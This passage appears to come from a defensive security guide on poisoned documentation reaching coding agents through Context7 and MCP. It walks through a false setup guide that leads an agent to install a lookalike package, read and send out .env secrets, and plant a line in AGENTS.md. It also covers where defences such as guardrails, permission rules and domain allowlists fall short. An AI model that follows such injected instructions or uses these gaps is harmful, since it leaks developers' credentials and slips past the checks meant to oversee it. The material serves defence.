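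An offline server can still use public libraries imported from a file. Context7's *Library Import* explains that an administrator selects up to 50 libraries at a time on the website, downloads their snippets and uploads them to the company's server. The server can't refresh these libraries, so their text stays the same until someone imports a newer copy. The file apparently leaves out library owners' rules, since the guide mentions only code and text snippets. The team can search the file for suspicious passages before importing it.

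But if the false guide was in the index when the team downloaded the file, no correction will arrive automatically. If the team schedules regular imports, new text arrives without anyone reading it, much as it does from the public service.

The in-house server also needs its own rules. By default, any signed-in member can add a repository, and the content policies don't apply to repositories the server processes itself. A developer who added the attacker's copy by mistake could make it available to colleagues. The administrator account's default password is `admin`, which the company has to change immediately.

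Some companies block their agents' internet access entirely and provide no outside documentation. This keeps a poisoned guide from reaching the agents, but as Upstash engineer Ozcan points out in *Context7 Library Import*, it leaves them to rely on outdated training data and guesswork.

### Inspecting MCP traffic

A team that still uses outside documentation can inspect it before the model receives it. The security company Trail of Bits released a beta tool for this, mcp-context-protector, in July 2025. The tool relays messages between the agent and an MCP server. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes how it checks both the server's tool descriptions and the text the tools return.

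When a user first connects a server, mcp-context-protector blocks it until the user approves its instructions and tool descriptions. It then saves the approved versions, which Trail of Bits calls pinning. If a tool's description changes later, the program blocks that tool until the user approves the new wording. If the server's instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

Pinning protects against a server that becomes malicious after the user has approved it, but it doesn't stop the false setup guide. The description of Context7's `query-docs` tool can stay the same for months while the documentation behind it changes every day, so a server that works as intended can still deliver an attacker's text.

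The user can also have mcp-context-protector scan every tool response with a guardrail, a system that looks for prompt injection and other unsafe content. The program supports Meta's LlamaFirewall, and developers can add others. If the guardrail flags a response, mcp-context-protector holds it back and sends the agent an error message. The user can read the response and release it if it is harmless. If a team connects Context7 through this program without turning on response scanning, the documentation reaches the agent without a check for prompt injection.

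A guardrail has a reasonable chance of catching the step that reads `.env`, but it would probably accept a guide that only recommended `example-auth-core`, for the same reason that Context7's own classifier might. It also has no access to the conversation, so it can't compare the guide with the user's request. LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck reads the whole history for signs that the agent has departed from the user's goals, but mcp-context-protector can't use it. Even AlignmentCheck might accept the false package, since installing a login package fits a request for a login page.

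The program inspects only MCP traffic. Context7 and Context Hub both offer command-line tools, and documentation that an agent fetches with them does not pass through MCP.

Reviewing flagged responses also takes time and interrupts the agent's work. Trail of Bits warns that people who have to approve frequent changes may start to miss signs of an attack, and suggests that security engineers handle the reviews centrally in such cases. In May 2026, the NSA described security proxies for MCP as limited and still maturing, and said they might offer partial protection.

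### How much to rely on the model

If the guide reaches the model, the model may still refuse to follow it. Researchers usually measure this by planting instructions in tool results and counting how often the agent follows them. As with Context7's classifier, an attacker who can keep rewording the text is much more likely to succeed than one who gets a single attempt.

Also, a model that resists obvious instructions may not resist subtler attacks. In Qu and colleagues' study, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 followed none of the plain harmful instructions but ran some of the hidden examples. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may do better.

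A model that scores very well on a current injection test might still follow the false setup guide. These tests typically use instructions that conflict with the user's request, such as an instruction to send a private file to a stranger when the user asked for a summary of a web page. Training can teach a model to detect that conflict. Installing `example-auth-core` doesn't conflict with the request, because the user wants a login page and expects the agent to install what it needs. To reject the package, the model has to find out that the framework's publisher doesn't control it.

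An injection score is more relevant to the guide's second step, because many models would recognise sending login settings to an unknown company as suspicious. The attacker could make the transfer less obvious by leaving the step out of the guide and having the package read `.env` itself.

### Access to secrets and the network

Permission settings limit the damage when the model follows a poisoned guide. In Claude Code, the program, not the model, enforces these settings. Anthropic says that instructions in a prompt or in `CLAUDE.md` can't change what the program allows, so a retrieved guide presumably can't either.

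Approval prompts aren't enough to protect the `.env` file. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts for approval before it edits files or runs most commands, but it runs certain read-only commands without approval. Anthropic lists `cat`, which prints a file's contents, as one of these. The team therefore needs a rule that denies access to the file.

Such a rule may still leave a gap. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, the agent can reach files through its built-in tools or through shell commands and the programs they start. A rule for the built-in tools doesn't automatically cover those programs, which include the setup command in the false guide.

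A sandbox closes much of this gap because the operating system restricts everything that runs inside it. Anthropic states in its 2025 documentation that sandboxed commands can't read files that the permission settings deny or contact domains that nobody has approved. The agent could still install `example-auth-core`, but the package couldn't read `.env` or send anything to the attacker's server.

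The main drawback of blocking the agent's access to `.env` is that the application may need the file to run, in which case the agent can't test it properly. The team can give the agent a separate file with test passwords that don't work anywhere else, so an attacker who steals them gains very little.

Network limits are only as strict as the list of approved domains. The agent needs access to npm to install packages, and many teams also allow GitHub. In Noma's ContextCrush demonstration, the agent put the stolen secrets in a GitHub issue, and a list that allows all of GitHub wouldn't have stopped that. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy that allows only specific addresses and access methods. Such a proxy could let the agent download code from GitHub but not create issues, though it would have to decrypt the traffic to tell the two apart.

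Companies can set some of these limits centrally. Docker's *Organization policies* describes network rules that Docker's sandboxes apply to every outgoing request. Rule changes reach developers' machines within five minutes.

A sandbox protects the project only while the agent works inside it. If `example-auth-core` stays in the project, it will run with the real login settings once the team deploys the application.

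### Approval for packages and instruction files

In manual mode, Claude Code would normally prompt the developer before running `npm install example-auth-core`. But it might instead add the package to `package.json`, the project's list of dependencies, and then run `npm install`, which installs everything on the list. The prompt for that command wouldn't show the package's name, so the developer would have to notice the name when approving the change to `package.json`.

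Other modes involve the developer less. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether many actions can go ahead, but the agent still has to ask wherever the team has set an explicit rule, so a team can add one that always requires approval for installation commands. In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code skips the prompts.

A developer who sees the prompt may approve the package anyway because its name sounds right. A company can also control which packages its developers and agents can download. Chainguard's *chainctl libraries policy* describes rules that combine a malware check, lists of allowed and blocked packages, and a cooldown (normally a waiting period for new releases).

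A cooldown would stop `example-auth-core` if the attacker had published it the day before, and it gives security researchers time to find malware. It wouldn't stop an attacker who had published the package months earlier and waited. It can also delay urgent security fixes unless the team makes exceptions. A list of allowed packages would stop the older package too, but someone has to approve every new dependency.

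The guide's third step changes `AGENTS.md`. A team can require approval for edits to that file or deny them entirely, though shell commands may again bypass the restriction. Repository rules provide a second check. According to GitLab's *Custom rules*, a team can use Code Owners to set who must approve changes to the rules file for GitLab's own agents. Required approval keeps the false line out of colleagues' copies of the project, but the developer's agent might read it in the next session, before anyone has reviewed it.

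### Reviewing the new dependency

The person reviewing the agent's finished work can still reject `example-auth-core`. The name appears in both `package.json` and the lock file, but adding one package can change hundreds of lines in the lock file. `package.json` is the better place to start because it lists only the project's direct dependencies.

The reviewer can compare the account that publishes the package on npm with the publisher of `example-auth`. If they differ, the reviewer can look in the framework's repository for the change that introduced the new name and see who proposed it. This should take only a few minutes, and it would help even if the attacker had changed the official manual. Checking that the package exists or that the documentation mentions it isn't enough, and an agent asked to confirm the name through the same documentation service may retrieve the same false guide.

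The review may come too late to protect the developer's machine. A package can run code as soon as it is installed, and an agent may install it long before presenting its work. npm can install packages without running their installation scripts, but the package's code still runs when the agent tests the application. A team that rejects the package during review should replace any passwords and keys the agent could reach, and check `AGENTS.md` for the line that would make the next agent install it again.
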